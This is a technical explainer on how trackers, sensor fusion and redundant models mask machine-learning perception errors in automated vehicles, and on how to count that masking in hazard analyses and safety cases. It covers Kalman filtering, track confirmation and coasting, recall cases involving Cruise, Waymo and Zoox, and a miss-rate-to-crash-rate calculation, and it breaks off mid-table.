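# How tracking, sensor fusion and redundant models mask machine-learning errors, and how to claim credit for it in a hazard analysis

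## What it means for a wrong output to be masked

A wrong output from a learned component is masked when a later stage of the machine corrects it, fills the gap it leaves or outvotes it, so that the machine behaves as it would have if the output had been correct. Components that learn their task from data are often wrong, and their errors are often masked in this way. The idea comes from fault-tolerant computing, where designers have long built reliable machines out of parts that fail. It now matters to anyone who has to argue that a car or an aircraft with a learned component is safe enough to use.

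An automated car is approaching a stopped car at 40 km/h. Its object detector, a learned model that finds cars and people in the sensor data, processes ten frames a second. On two frames in a row, it detects nothing on the road. The automated car still brakes because its tracker, which keeps a running estimate of each object's position and motion (a track), predicts the stopped car's position for those two frames. The detector finds the stopped car again on the third frame. The gap lasts a fifth of a second, during which the automated car travels a little over two metres.

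Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) analyzed a system of this kind in *The missing link*. Its detector used lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, and its tracker dropped a car only after nine missed frames in a row, so two misses would not make it lose the car. Nine is the setting of one research system. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses both the scenario and the number, so it is not independent evidence for the figure.

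### From the sensor to the brakes

The car in the example has a short chain of software. Real systems have more components working in parallel. The typical architecture in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) has eight separate computer vision components feeding later stages. But the stages come in roughly the same order everywhere, and each can do something different with a wrong output.

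The first stage is the sensor, whose signal may contain too little of an object for any detector to find if the object is in fog, in the dark or behind a parked lorry. The detector then turns each frame into a list of boxes, each with a position, a class such as "car" or "cyclist", and a confidence score. It usually drops boxes that score below a threshold, which removes a few phantom objects but also causes it to miss a few real but faint ones.

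The tracker joins detections from successive frames into tracks. It can continue a track through a gap in detections (coasting), and it can hold back a new object until the detector has reported it several times. But if the detector puts a car in slightly the wrong place frame after frame, the tracker may compute a wrong speed from those positions.

Fusion combines data from several sensors. If the camera pipeline misses a car but the radar picks up an echo from it, fusion may keep the car or discard it, depending on the rule its designers chose. Some systems fuse first and track afterwards.

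The planner can mask errors because it has few actions to choose from. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Pham Cong and Ho, 2026) describes a braking controller that places each object on the road and ignores everything outside a corridor 2.4 metres wide. For the remaining objects, it computes the deceleration that would stop the car 2 metres behind the most constraining one, then converts that deceleration into one of three commands: keep speed, decelerate or brake hard. An error of half a metre changes the computed deceleration slightly, but the car behaves the same unless the change crosses a boundary between two commands.

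Pham Cong and Ho ran one detector at a coarse and at a fine image resolution on 3,376 frames from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. Changing the resolution changed the controller's braking loss, a score of how well its command fits the scene, on 273 frames, about 8 per cent. This suggests that detection quality and braking quality are only loosely related. It doesn't give a masking rate, because both resolutions may have produced much the same detections on some of the other frames. None of the recordings were made at night or in rain.

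Last come the controls, which turn the command into brake pressure. No software after this point can correct an error.

### Masking, and its neighbours

A component's wrong output is masked when a later stage corrects, bridges or outvotes it so that it does not change what the machine does. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a failure as a system's departure from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the cause of an error. They point out that many errors never reach the system's external state. Salay and colleagues use the word "misperception" for a frame in which a perception component's output differs from the correct answer. A masked misperception is an error that does not lead to a failure in the car's behaviour.

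Two other things look like masking to an observer outside the vehicle. One is an error that does not matter. If the detector misses a parked van two streets away, for example, no later stage corrects the miss or needs to. Salay and colleagues call such misperceptions benign. To show that an error is benign, an analyst needs facts about the driving situation. To show that the system masks it, the analyst needs facts about the tracker, the sensor fusion or whichever other component corrects the error.

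The other is recovery. Suppose the miss lasts long enough for the brakes to release briefly, and the car then compensates by braking harder. Nobody gets hurt, but the car did behave differently, so strictly this is a failure with a harmless outcome. Only closed-loop testing, where the car's actions affect what it perceives next, can reveal this. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that re-planning can compensate for errors in such tests. Comparing detections with the correct answers can't show recovery because it doesn't include that feedback.

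Masking also differs from detecting an error and going to a safe state. Nelson's review of fault-tolerant hardware treats error detection and fault masking as separate mechanisms, alongside confinement, reconfiguration and recovery. The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* illustrates the difference with a driverless train. If the train's lidar fails and the software notices, the train can continue with cameras alone, at lower speed and with more distance to obstacles. This is degradation, which keeps the train safe but makes it late. If the train instead uses the median output of three obstacle detectors, one wrong output is masked and the train runs on time.

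The median rule can mask a wrong output without raising an alarm, and so can a tracker that bridges two missed frames. This is convenient for passengers, but it makes the analyst's job harder because a record of how the train or car behaved will not contain the masked errors.

### Four kinds of wrong output

It helps to sort misperceptions by what is wrong with them, since a stage that absorbs one kind may pass another straight on.

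- A missed detection, or false negative, is a real object that the detector does not report in a given frame.
- A false detection, or false positive, is a reported object that is not there. *HALO* (2025), which describes a safety architecture for driverless racing cars, warns of erratic driving as the car tries to avoid an obstacle that does not exist.
- A wrong position or speed leaves the object in the list but puts it in the wrong place or gives it the wrong motion.
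- A wrong class leaves the object where it is under the wrong label, a cyclist as a pedestrian, say. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) lists misclassification, along with wrong positions, among the detection errors that can spread downstream and degrade the forecast of how others will move.

Several of these kinds of error can cause the same accident. In the stopped-car case, Salay and colleagues note that the car might stop braking because the detector misses the car ahead, or the software places that car outside the lane or computes that it is moving. They analyse only the misses and assume that everything else about a detected car is correct, so the best worked example in this field covers one of the four kinds of error.

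Whether an error is masked also depends on how it develops over time. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) models perception as the true environment plus an error term, and concentrates on three forms of that term: random jumps, measurement noise and bounded bias. Averaging over several frames reduces noise but not a bias that is the same on every frame.

### The vocabulary of hazard analysis

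A hazard is a state of the whole system that could lead to harm, such as a car no longer braking when a stopped vehicle is close ahead. Hazard analysis is the search for such states, their causes and their consequences.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a form of this search that works forward. The analyst lists the components and the ways each can fail, then works out how each failure would affect the rest of the system. A fault tree works backward from a system failure to the combinations of events that could cause it. In the *Planning for Mistakes* example, a train door traps a passenger if the vision model misses the passenger and the pressure sensor in the door also fails, or if an operator has switched the safety systems off. In the first case both the model and the sensor must fail, so a working sensor masks the model's error. A safety case is a structured argument, supported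 by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

FMEA fits learned components a little awkwardly. It starts from failures, and a learned component can contribute to an accident without failing at all.

### Wrong and safe, accurate and unsafe

Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, classify the ways in which a learned component's output can lead the system into a hazardous state, which they call hazard contribution modes. They distinguish four modes by whether the output is expected and whether it is accurate or comes with error. An expected output is the sort that the requirements and validation would lead an engineer to anticipate.

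An expected and accurate output can be hazardous. For example, a lane-keeping system might perfectly measure its distance to an old lane marking that a road crew has replaced. An expected output with error might put the lane boundary farther away than it is. A drone produces an unexpected and accurate output if it has learned to bank left to avoid collisions, which is often a good move, and does so when it meets another aircraft head-on, where the rules of the air require both to bank right. An example of an unexpected output with error is a failure to detect a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background.

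The scheme is useful for describing masking because it judges an output against three separate limits. The accuracy bound is how close an output must be to the reference value to count as accurate. The requirement is looser, so an inaccurate output can still be operationally acceptable, and it has failed only when it breaks the requirement. Engineers derive the safety threshold from the safe limits of the whole system and then apportion it to the component, so it may differ from both the accuracy bound and the requirement.

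Smith and colleagues illustrate this with five errors on a diagram. The diagram has no units, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a stopped car is 30 metres ahead, distance estimates within 1 metre count as accurate, the requirement allows errors of up to 2 metres, and braking starts too late if the estimate is more than half a metre too long.

| Estimated distance | Accurate? | Meets the requirement? | Safe? |
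|---|---|---|---|
| 28.5 m | no | yes | yes |
| 30.3 m | yes | yes | yes |
| 30.8 m | yes | yes | no |
| 31.5 m | no | yes | no |
| 33.0 m | no | no | no |

The estimate of 28.5 metres is wrong but safe, because it only makes the car brake early. The estimate of 30.8 metres is unsafe even though it is accurate, which can happen when an engineer bases the accuracy bound on what the detector can achieve without checking what safe braking requires. An estimate of 27 metres would violate the requirement and still be safe for this hazard, but braking much too early might cause a collision from behind, so each hazard needs its own threshold.

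If the car also has a radar that measures the distance correctly, and fusion averages the two readings, the error halves. The detector's estimate can then be a full metre too long before the car brakes late, so an estimate of 30.8 metres is now safe. Adding the radar changes the safety threshold that applies to the detector, but not the detector itself. If the radar is removed, or has the same bias as the camera, the threshold returns to its earlier value.

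This kind of masking does little against outputs that are accurate but hazardous, because there is no wrong value to correct. A second camera would detect the same old lane marking as the first. Smith and colleagues allow for a mechanism that suppresses such an output, which they also call masking, but their argument for it assumes that the system can detect when the output has crossed the safety threshold.

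The scheme is conceptual and not based on an experiment. Smith and colleagues present it as a guide to thinking rather than a complete list, and they want analysts to use it alongside FMEA.

### Why the detector's error rate does not settle the matter

If the safety threshold depends on the rest of the system, then so does masking, and no test of the detector alone can establish it. It depends on the situation too. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, have a neat way to show this. They take the list of detected objects S, insert a hypothetical object o with position and motion x, and check whether the planner's action π changes. The set of places where it does is

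Z(S) = { x : π(S ∪ {o}) ≠ π(S) }.

A single missed object outside this set does not change the current action. For a simple braking controller, the set is a stretch of road in front of the car that varies with speed, path and the current command. It shrinks when the car is already slowing down. When the car is already braking hard, the set is empty because no stronger command exists, so the detector could miss another car ahead without changing the command.

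The test covers only one moment and one planner, and an object that makes no difference now may matter a second later. Even so, the test rules out any fixed list of harmless misses.

Pham Cong and Ho describe a case in which missing an object leads to better driving than detecting it, the reverse of the usual ranking of errors. At coarse resolution, their detector misses a bus that is outside the car's path, and the car correctly keeps its speed. At fine resolution, the detector finds the bus, but the software wrongly places it in the path and the car brakes hard unnecessarily. They also found that the same change in perception can help one downstream system and harm another.

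An analyst who wants to rely on masking must therefore establish, for a particular system in particular situations, which errors the system masks and how long a gap in detection the car can tolerate. A tracker that bridges two missed frames may not help when an object is assigned the wrong class. Salay and colleagues calculate the tolerable gap using hazardous misperception patterns, which pair a driving situation with the sequences of misperceptions that would cause a crash in it.

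An average error rate is a poor guide to how often masking fails. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a hypothetical obstacle detector that is right 99.99 per cent of the time but consistently misses people in wheelchairs. A tracker cannot bridge that gap in detections, because it begins when the person comes into view and never ends.

Credit for masking is a reduction in a claimed hazard rate, or in what the designers require of a component, because something further down the chain is expected to absorb its errors. Claiming this credit is tempting because the accuracy target for a learned component is itself a trade-off, as the National Academies describe it, between the cost of data, the resulting error rate, and the cost of dealing with errors elsewhere in the design. Such credit needs rules because a wrong claim can go unnoticed for a long time, since the car drives just as it would with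 a better detector for as long as the masking holds.

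## Which errors a tracker absorbs, and which it prolongs or creates

A tracker can keep an object through two frames of missed detections because it predicts each object's position before the next frame arrives. The prediction helps when it is closer to the truth than the detector's output. When it is further from the truth, the tracker can prolong an error after the detector has recovered, or create one that the detector never made.

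### One tracking cycle

Most trackers repeat the same steps on every frame. In this example, a car whose detector runs ten times a second, as before, is following another car.

The tracker first predicts where the lead car should be a tenth of a second later, based on its last estimate of the car's position and speed. It then applies a gate, which rules out any pairing of a track and a detection that are too far apart to be the same object. The tracker in *Smart Surveillance* (Alve and Siddique, 2024) allows a pairing only if the overlap between the predicted and detected boxes is at least 0.3 of the total area they cover. Association picks the best overall set of pairings from those that remain, and the update step moves each matched track towards its detection.

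A detection that matches no track starts a new one, which stays provisional until it passes a confirmation rule. Under M-of-N confirmation, the tracker accepts the new track only after M detections in N consecutive frames. An established track that matches no detection coasts, and the tracker deletes it after a set number of misses.

The usual method for the predict and update steps is the Kalman filter. It stores an estimate x of the object's position and velocity, and a matrix P that describes how uncertain the estimate is. Chen (2026), in *Edge-Aware Thermal Infrared UAV Swarm Tracking*, sets out the standard equations, given here in simpler notation. The prediction is

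x⁻ = F x

P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q

F is the motion model. If it assumes constant velocity, it adds speed multiplied by elapsed time to the position. Q is the extra uncertainty that the designers allow for movements the model leaves out, such as braking. When a detection z arrives, the filter computes

K = P⁻ Hᵀ (H P⁻ Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

x⁺ = x⁻ + K (z − H x⁻)

P⁺ = (I − K H) P⁻

H selects the quantities that the detector measures, usually position but not speed. R describes the detector's noise, and I is the identity matrix. The gain K determines how far the estimate moves towards the detection. If the filter predicts that the lead car is 30 metres away, the detector measures 30.6 metres and the gain for position is 0.2, the new estimate is 30.12 metres.

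When no detection arrives, the filter skips the update, so

x⁺ = x⁻ and P⁺ = P⁻

When the detector misses an object, the tracker uses its prediction as the estimate, and the uncertainty grows because no measurement reduces it. Suppose the standard errors are 0.2 metres for position and 0.5 m/s for speed, and the two errors are independent. The standard error of the position rises to 0.22 metres after two missed frames and to 0.49 metres after nine, excluding the process noise Q.

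### What happens to each kind of error

Whether the tracker absorbs an error depends mostly on how long the error lasts.

| Error | What the tracker usually absorbs | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | A gap of a few frames in an established track | An object the detector never finds, or a gap longer than the coasting limit |
| False detection | A ghost that appears for one frame | A ghost that reappears in the same place frame after frame |
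| Wrong position or speed | Jitter around the true value | The same offset on every frame |
| Wrong class | One wrong label, if the tracker combines labels over time | A constant wrong label, or label changes that restart the motion estimate |

Coasting works only on an established track. If the detector has never found an object, the tracker has nothing to continue, however long it is allowed to coast. Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian on every other frame. If the tracker has already confirmed her track, it coasts through each one-frame gap and the planner receives her position without interruption. But if she has just stepped out from behind a van, a tracker that requires three detections in a row to confirm a track never confirms hers, so it doesn't mask the misses.

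The Kalman filter handles jitter better than other errors, because a low gain lets one bad position move the track only a little. Chen's modified filter also lowers the gain, by raising the measurement noise covariance R, when the detected box has a very different shape from the predicted one. But when the lead car really brakes, a low gain makes the filter treat the first few unexpectedly close positions partly as noise, so the estimated speed falls late.

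A tracker does not remove a steady bias, and the filter's estimate of its own uncertainty, P, does not reflect the bias because the equations for P do not contain the measurement z. P shrinks as detections arrive, whether they are right or wrong. A changing bias also corrupts the speed estimate. At 10 frames per second, a position error that grows by 10 centimetres a frame produces a false speed of 1 m/s.

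A tracker can correct a bias in its detections if it has something to compare them with. The tracker in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) stored an estimate of the camera detector's distance bias for each object, and it had lidar measurements to compare the camera's detections with.

Wrong class labels are harder to sort because trackers use labels in different ways. Some ignore them when computing motion, while others choose a motion model by class, since a cyclist and a lorry move differently. In the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, the software repeatedly changed its label for a pedestrian with a bicycle. It recomputed her trajectory from scratch each time, according to *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a mailing-list summary of the official investigation.

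### The price of confirmation

Suppose a detector reports a ghost at a particular spot on 1 per cent of frames, and each frame is independent of the others. The probability of a ghost there on three given frames in a row is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

A three-in-a-row rule cuts the false-detection rate at a given spot from one in a hundred to one in a million. At ten frames a second, a false track would appear at that spot about once every 28 hours. With a hundred such spots around the car, a false track would appear somewhere about every 17 minutes.

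Waiting for repeated detections delays the confirmation of real objects. The tracker confirms a real object on its third detection, at best 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 40 km/h travels 2.2 metres in that time. If the detector finds a real object on 90 per cent of frames, again independently, it has a 73 per cent chance of detecting the object on all of the first three.

A three-of-four rule confirms the object within four frames 95 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent for three in a row, but lets through about four ghosts in a million instead of one. On these numbers, the trade-off looks worthwhile.

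But the calculation depends heavily on ghosts being independent from frame to frame. If a ghost on one frame has an even chance of reappearing on the next, the probability of three in a row is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 400. The rule is still useful, but an analyst who claimed one in a million would understate the probability by a factor of 2,500.

Alve and Siddique measured the same trade-off on pedestrians in two short street videos. They varied the number of detections needed to confirm a track, using a tracker that could coast for three frames. Raising the number from one to five reduced false positives from 239 to 87, but it also reduced the share of partly hidden people that the tracker reported from 56.5 to 45.4 per cent. On thermal videos of drones, Chen found that suppressing unconfirmed tracks slightly improved the overall tracking score, from 0.8236 to 0.8254 on a scale from 0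 to 1.

### The price of coasting

The system that Salay and colleagues analysed dropped a car after nine missed frames, or 0.9 seconds at ten frames a second. Suppose the lead car begins to brake at 3 m/s² just as the detector loses it, and the tracker assumes constant speed. The position error after 0.9 seconds is

½ × 3 × 0.9² ≈ 1.2 metres

The estimated speed is also 2.7 m/s too high. Both errors are in the dangerous direction, because the lead car is closer and slower than the tracker estimates. The position error grows with the square of the time, so after two missed frames it is only 6 centimetres. A coasting limit that seems only somewhat long can therefore be much riskier than a short one.

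In principle, the planner can use the growing uncertainty in P as a warning, but that uncertainty covers sudden braking only if the designers made Q large enough. In the earlier example, the standard error after nine missed frames was 0.49 metres, and the actual error here is about two and a half times that.

When the detector finds the object again, whether the detection corrects the track depends on the object's size. A car 4 metres long still overlaps its misplaced track by a little over half, seen from above, so the detection passes a gate of 0.3 and corrects the track. A pedestrian who was walking at 1.5 m/s and stopped when the misses began is 1.35 metres behind her track after 0.9 seconds and no longer overlaps it. A tracker with that gate would start a second, provisional track for the real pedestrian while the old track kept moving, so its output would be wrong for the next few frames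 even though the detector was right again.

To test how much coasting helps, Alve and Siddique randomly deleted detections from two videos containing 250 frames and 18 people. They scored the tracker with MOTA, a standard measure that starts at 100 per cent and subtracts misses, false positives and identity switches as a share of the number of true objects. With 30 per cent of detections removed, the score fell from 69.2 to 48.3 without coasting, but only from 67.1 to 65.7 with three frames of coasting. When the tracker coasted by repeating the last box instead of predicting motion, it scored 61.7.

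Coasting lowered the score by 2.1 points when the detector worked normally and raised it by 17.4 points when the detector lost 30 per cent of its detections. That is a strong result for isolated misses, but the experiment favours coasting. Alve and Siddique point out that they removed detections at random, whereas real misses cluster when one object hides another, which makes long gaps more likely.

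They also varied the coasting length while leaving the detections alone:

| Frames of coasting | MOTA | False positives | Partly hidden people reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.2 | 53 | 42.8% |
| 1 | 68.8 | 78 | 45.9% |
| 3 | 67.1 | 130 | 49.7% |
| 5 | 65.0 | 179 | 52.9% |
| 10 | 58.3 | 302 | 56.7% |

With longer coasting, the tracker found more of the hidden people, but false positives rose almost sixfold because it also kept boxes for people who had left. Alve and Siddique recommend coasting for one to three frames. Their setting is video surveillance, and MOTA counts a missed person and a phantom person as equally bad. For a car, failing to brake for a person and braking for a phantom are not equally bad, so an analyst should not apply this recommendation to a vehicle.

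A tracker may keep an unmatched track in memory for many frames without reporting it to the next stage. In another comparison, Alve and Siddique extended this memory from 1 frame to 15 in a standard tracker. The tracker then kept each person's identity more consistent, but the share of partly hidden people it reported barely changed, from 39.9 to 39.4 per cent. The planner receives nothing from such a track during a gap, so the longer memory masks no misses while the gap lasts. The memory setting is easy to mistake for the reporting time, so the analyst has to find out how long the tracker *reports* a coasting track.

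Chen found an even shorter optimum on thermal videos of drone swarms, where both the standard Kalman filter and a modified version scored best with one frame of coasting. The drones are about ten pixels wide and turn quickly, so a constant-velocity prediction soon misses them. The gain from that one frame was tiny, and the result is weak evidence about cars, which are bigger and cannot change direction as fast. But it does show that the best coasting length depends on how predictably the objects move.

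Chen compared detectors using the same tracker. The detector with the highest detection score, 0.483, produced a tracking score of 0.713, while another scored only 0.435 on detection but 0.844 on tracking. Chen calls this the detection-tracking paradox. Switching to a detector with a higher detection score can therefore worsen what the planner receives, so any claim about masking needs new evidence after the change.

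### Misses and ghosts that last

Standard probabilistic trackers assume that the detector's errors are independent from frame to frame. Motro and Ghosh argue that this is unrealistic for learned detectors, because a detector that misses a car in one frame will probably miss it again in the next, nearly identical frame. In their example from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, their detector loses a distant black car for three frames and then finds it again.

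Their tracker keeps a probability that each object exists. Suppose this is 0.999 before the gap, and the detector misses a real car on 5 per cent of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability after three of them is

(0.05³ × 0.999) / (0.05³ × 0.999 + 0.001) ≈ 0.11

The tracker has almost dropped a car that is still there. When the detector finds the car again, the tracker may well treat it as a new object.

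Motro and Ghosh add a hidden yes-or-no property to each track, which they call detectability. The detector cannot find an object that is not detectable. Detectability can change from one frame to the next, but it tends to persist. In their example, an object is detectable 95 per cent of the time in the long run, and the probability that it is detectable moves halfway back to that average with each frame. With these values, the probability that the car exists after three misses is 0.875.

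The difference comes from the second and third misses. With these settings, a car that has just become undetectable has slightly more than an even chance of staying undetectable on the next frame. If the detector always finds detectable cars, a car that is present has about a 0.7 per cent chance of being missed three times in a row, compared with about 0.01 per cent if misses were independent. Three misses in a row are therefore much weaker evidence that the car has gone.

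A tracker that is slower to drop tracks also keeps them for longer after the objects have left. Storing detectability in the track doesn't help with an object the detector has never found, because that object has no track.

The opposite problem is that a tracker can give a ghost a high probability of existing. In another KITTI scene, the detector repeatedly reports a vehicle beside the road where there is only a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles. Its confidence is about 0.15 each time, so each detection is probably false. Motro and Ghosh calculate, in a simplified example, that a tracker which treats four such detections as independent would give the ghost a 0.998 probability of existing. The detections are not independent, because they all come from the same clutter.

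Their remedy is to track ghosts too, and to estimate for each track whether it is genuine or false. They assume that false objects rarely move and rarely survive a change of viewing angle. On ten KITTI scenes with 281 vehicles, they removed each addition in turn to measure its effect:

| Detector | Full tracker (MOTA) | Without detectability | Without the genuine-or-false estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
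| Strong lidar detector | 86.6 | 86.4 | 81.4 |
| Lightweight lidar detector | 74.7 | 73.4 | 60.6 |
| Camera with sparse lidar | 46.5 | 45.7 | 33.4 |

Modelling persistent ghosts made far more difference than modelling persistent misses. For the strong detector, modelling detectability made little difference, perhaps because the tracker already accounted for objects hidden behind others. So the jump from 0.11 to 0.875 illustrates the mechanism well, but it is a poor guide to the average benefit.

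The assumptions about ghosts also need checking in a hazard analysis. A stopped car does not move either, and its viewing angle hardly changes for a car approaching from directly behind. These are the conditions of the stopped-car example, where treating the stopped car as a ghost would be a dangerous mistake. Motro and Ghosh's average scores do not show how often their tracker makes this mistake.

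Some false detections survive even a strict confirmation rule. In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) simulated memory bits stuck at 1 while an object detector processed a 126-frame driving video. They counted a false region as persistent if it appeared in at least 10 of 15 frames. At 30 frames a second, 15 frames last half a second, which they chose to match the time available to react to a false target. About 1.8 per cent of faults in the network's intermediate values and 3 per cent of faults in its stored weights produced a persistent false region. Persistent misses were much less common.

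These percentages do not apply to ordinary model errors, which have other causes. But a confirmation rule counts detections regardless of cause, so a roadside sign that looks like a car in every frame would pass as easily as a false detection caused by a stuck bit.

### When the prediction is the error

Most automated cars also have a motion prediction stage, which forecasts the paths of other road users over the next few seconds. Like a coasting tracker, it relies on assumptions about how objects move. Manufacturers' recall filings with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describe several cases in which the forecast was wrong.

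On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated San Francisco city bus, which had two sections connected by a joint. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), Cruise states that its software initially perceived both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop. The rear section then blocked the car's view of the front one. When the bus slowed, the software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late.

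Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* reports an impact at about 10 mph (16 km/h), with no injuries. It explains that the car reacted to the predicted movement of the front section instead of the actual movement of the rear.

The rear of the bus was directly in front of the car, and neither account mentions a failure to detect it. Coasting is supposed to fill gaps in the data, but here a prediction about the hidden front section outweighed measurements of the visible rear. A car with a simpler tracker, one that had no model of articulated buses and followed the rear section as a single box, might well have braked in time.

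Cruise called the problem exceptionally rare and said its cars had driven over a million driverless miles without another such collision. But the company had introduced the software responsible only on 12 January, ten weeks before the crash, so any miles driven before then are not evidence of how often the error occurs. Cruise's simulations, which also suggested that the error was rare, are better evidence, although the company did not publish them in its account. The recall covered 300 driving systems.

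On 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards through Phoenix, with the pickup angled across a centre turn lane and the traffic lane beside it. A Waymo car predicted the pickup's motion wrongly and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt. The following February, Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 vehicles.

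Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong prediction to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. Many motion models assume that a vehicle travels in the direction it faces. Motro and Ghosh's tracker, for example, stores each vehicle's speed along the vehicle's own axis. A pickup that faces backwards at an angle violates that assumption on every frame. Waymo does not describe its motion model in either account, so it is only a guess that this assumption caused the collisions. But if the assumption is wrong, more frames of accurate detections do not correct the forecast. The second car made the same mistake about the same truck, so it was no safeguard.

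A prediction can also do harm by being too certain. In April 2025 an empty robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, collided with a car in Las Vegas. According to Carrier Management (2025), the robotaxi slowed and steered right because it expected the other car to continue forward, but that car stopped. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox describes the cause as an "inaccurately confident prediction" at speeds over 40 mph. A less certain prediction might have let the planner allow for both possibilities, just as a large P lets it avoid relying on a coasting track.

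The opposite error is to drop a track too soon. Zoox reported such a risk in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). When one of its vehicles was stopped or barely moving and a person was lying right beside it, the vehicle could in rare cases set off without continuing to detect that person. Zoox added that losing track of someone like this is highly unlikely while the vehicle is moving.

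The filing shows why a single coasting limit cannot suit every situation, although it does not attribute the problem to a particular deletion rule. A cyclist who goes undetected for a second at a junction may well have ridden away, whereas a person lying next to a stationary car is probably still there.

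## Calculating when a run of missed detections becomes dangerous

How long a car can safely miss an object depends on what the car is doing. A one-second gap in detection is harmless while the car waits at a red light, but may cause a crash while it is braking behind a stationary queue. Salay and colleagues therefore define a separate hazardous misperception pattern for each dangerous situation. With enough of these patterns, an analyst can calculate a crash rate from a detector's miss rate.

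The first part of a pattern describes a situation in which a certain wrong action by the car would end in a crash. The second part lists every sequence of misperceptions that would cause that action. A drive matches the pattern if it contains both the situation and one of those sequences.

One of their examples is a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. The wrong action is to turn when an oncoming car is too close. The turning car might do this because its detector misses the oncoming car for several frames, or because its software repeatedly misjudges the oncoming car's position and so computes the wrong speed for it. The description of the situation leaves out perception, so one team can study how the vehicle moves while another studies the detector's errors.

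### From the crash back to the number of misses

In the stopped-car case, the automated car drives at 40 km/h, or 11.11 m/s. It normally brakes at 2.01 m/s² and can manage 2.86 m/s² in an emergency. Its policy is to stop 4 metres behind the stopped car, so it starts to brake at a distance of

11.11² / (2 × 2.01) + 4 ≈ 34.7 metres

If the software loses the stopped car, the automated car stops braking. When the software finds the stopped car again, the automated car has to brake harder to make up for the interruption. At speed v, the automated car can no longer avoid a collision once the remaining distance is less than v² / (2 × 2.86).

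Salay and colleagues used this physics and a simulation to find the shortest interruption that causes a crash. It begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car and lasts 0.48 seconds. They assume that the automated car accelerates at its maximum of 3.02 m/s² throughout, as it might on an empty road.

With 19.65 metres left, normal braking has slowed the car to 7.9 m/s. After 0.48 seconds of acceleration, it is travelling at 9.4 m/s with 15.5 metres left, just over the 15.4 metres it needs for emergency braking. A hundredth of a second later, there is no longer enough room for emergency braking.

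At ten frames a second, 0.48 seconds rounds up to five frames. But braking does not stop at the first miss, because the tracker coasts and drops the stopped car only after nine missed frames in a row. The number of misses needed is therefore

9 + 5 = 14

This calculation assumes that the car brakes again as soon as the detector finds the stopped car. A tracker that confirms new objects only after three detections in a row would delay braking by two of the five frames, so a run of 12 misses would be enough to be dangerous.

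*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes crashes with a similar cause. When the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, emergency braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and the car crashed in 27.3 per cent of runs. The crashes happened after the vehicle reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object. The 0.4 seconds is close to Salay and colleagues' 0.48, but the situation was different, with a moving vehicle ahead, so the agreement may be partly luck.

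Salay and colleagues count any 14 misses during the approach as a match, whether or not they are consecutive, because some broken sequences are dangerous too. This also counts many harmless sequences; for example, the tracker would bridge most scattered misses. They accept the overcount and assume every match ends in a crash.

### From a miss rate to a crash rate

The pattern is the core of a safety-case template that Salay and colleagues call the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). They designed it to show how a detector's performance affects the safety of the whole vehicle, which earlier safety cases did not do. For example, the claim for the vehicle might be a limit on crashes per million miles, while the claim for the detector might be that it identifies 87 per cent of traffic lights.

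ISCaP makes the connection by multiplication. For each pattern,

crash probability ≤ E × M × C

E is how often the situation arises, M is the probability that the misperceptions match the pattern when it does, and C is the probability that a match ends in a crash. The analyst adds up the results for all patterns, plus an allowance for crashes that no pattern covers. Salay and colleagues suggest basing the allowance on a US catalogue of pre-crash scenarios that accounts for 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes. That would leave 0.6 per cent of crashes uncovered, provided that automated cars crash in the same ways as cars driven by people.

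The template splits M by conditions that affect perception, such as weather, lighting or the colour of a car. The worked example has two conditions: crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, and all other scenes, called normal here.

Salay and colleagues ran a lidar detector on KITTI frames that contained a car ahead. It missed that car in 5.2 per cent of 1,479 normal frames and 4.5 per cent of 67 crowded ones. A small sample can be lucky, so they replaced each measured rate m with the upper end of its 99 per cent confidence interval, where N is the number of frames:

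m + 2.58 × √( m (1 − m) / N )

This gives 6.7 per cent for normal scenes and 11.0 per cent for crowded ones.

The next step turns a miss rate per frame into the probability of 14 misses. Braking gently from 40 km/h takes 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames. If the detector misses the car with probability p on each frame, independently of the other frames, the probability of at least 14 misses is the upper tail of a binomial distribution:

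M = Σ C(55, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to 55

Here C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55.

| | Normal scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
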